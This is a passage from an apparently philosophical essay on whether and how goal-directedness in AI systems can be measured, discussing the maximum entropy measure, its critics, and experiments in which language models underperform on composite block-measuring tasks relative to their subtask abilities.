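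An experimenter can rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal by changing the situation. She can replace the cheese with an equally filling food, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. No finite series of tests will leave just one description, but the same is true of most scientific hypotheses. A researcher usually needs to distinguish only the goals that would affect what she does next.

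A measure can also depend on a choice without being subjective. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but everyone who measures carefully gets the same answer once we say which speed we mean. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the mouse's possible goal and the relevant variables should calculate the same score. Anyone who gives this reply must concede that no system has a degree of goal-directedness apart from such choices. That is a larger concession for someone asking what a thought is about than for an engineer comparing two models on the same task.

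Another difficulty is that the maximum entropy measure gives a mouse looking for cheese that isn't there a score of 0 for getting the cheese, because nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole would also score 0 for catching the mouse. A defender can say that the score correctly reflects a lack of evidence, and that the researcher should watch the cat when there is a mouse. But the cat is already waiting for a mouse, and the measure can't detect this from the cat's present behaviour and results.

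Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the mouse's environment is much simpler than real life. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and predicting either mouse requires working out what each expects the other to do. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. This seriously limits the measure's use, but it doesn't show that there is no goal-directedness to measure.

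Looking for goals inside a system raises separate problems. Two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and what a goal is may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse seeking cheese, for example, may register only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue against internal measures, trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. The failure of a few classifiers is weak evidence that there are no goals to find. In the coding study, researchers read a model's activity while it worked, rather than its weights, and could change what the model did next.

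Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and observe their behaviour, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. Someone who shares Dennett's view could reply that the only purpose of crediting a system with goals or beliefs is to predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helped to predict their choices in problems where one of two things might be true, though such problems cover only a small part of what language models do.

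### Whether the gap counts against reduction

A score below 1 on the block tasks means that a model did worse at the whole task than its performance on the parts predicted. A critic of the decomposition claim might conclude that the parts don't add up to the whole. But Everitt and colleagues had to choose tasks that divide naturally into subtasks in order to calculate what full use of a model's capabilities would achieve, so scores close to 1 are also informative. They mean that testing only the parts would have been enough to predict how well the model did at the whole task.

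The gap may mean that one component is missing. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models shown examples of simple tasks often failed to recognise and assemble the skills a composite task required. That explanation fits the block experiments less well, because the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right general approach. The Gemini models did better when the researchers told them which block to work on and let them finish before moving to the next. The researchers were supplying some of the organisation, much as tones helped brain-injured patients divide their time.

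The missing component would have to decide when to stop measuring, which depends on what the measurements are for. Suppose single readings put three blocks at 9.8, 9.5 and 5.2 cm. If the task is to build the tallest tower of two blocks, these readings are enough, since the first two blocks are clearly the tallest. If the task is to build two towers from all three blocks and make the lower one as tall as possible, the tallest block should stand alone, so the model needs to measure the first two again to find out which is taller. An engineer could write a rule to measure again whenever another reading might change the decision and is worth the effort, and she could test it with invented readings before connecting it to anything. The component therefore seems possible for blocks, but nobody has an equivalent rule for how long to keep finding out what a guest would like.

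Identifying the right action may not be enough either. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more measurements but did not take them, and GPT-OSS-20B reported a wall and then moved into it. A component that only supplied correct answers would not have helped these models. The component would also have to control what the rest of the system did, and engineers could test that only by connecting it to the other parts or to substitutes for them.

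A single gap of this kind is therefore weak evidence against reducing the behaviour to components. Closing the gap in newer models would not settle the question either, because training changes the whole network and the improvement may not come from any separate part.

Neither result would bear much on the strongest kind of reduction. These scores all measure how well a system pursues a goal a researcher specified, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the goal was the system's own or that the system had any thoughts about blocks.
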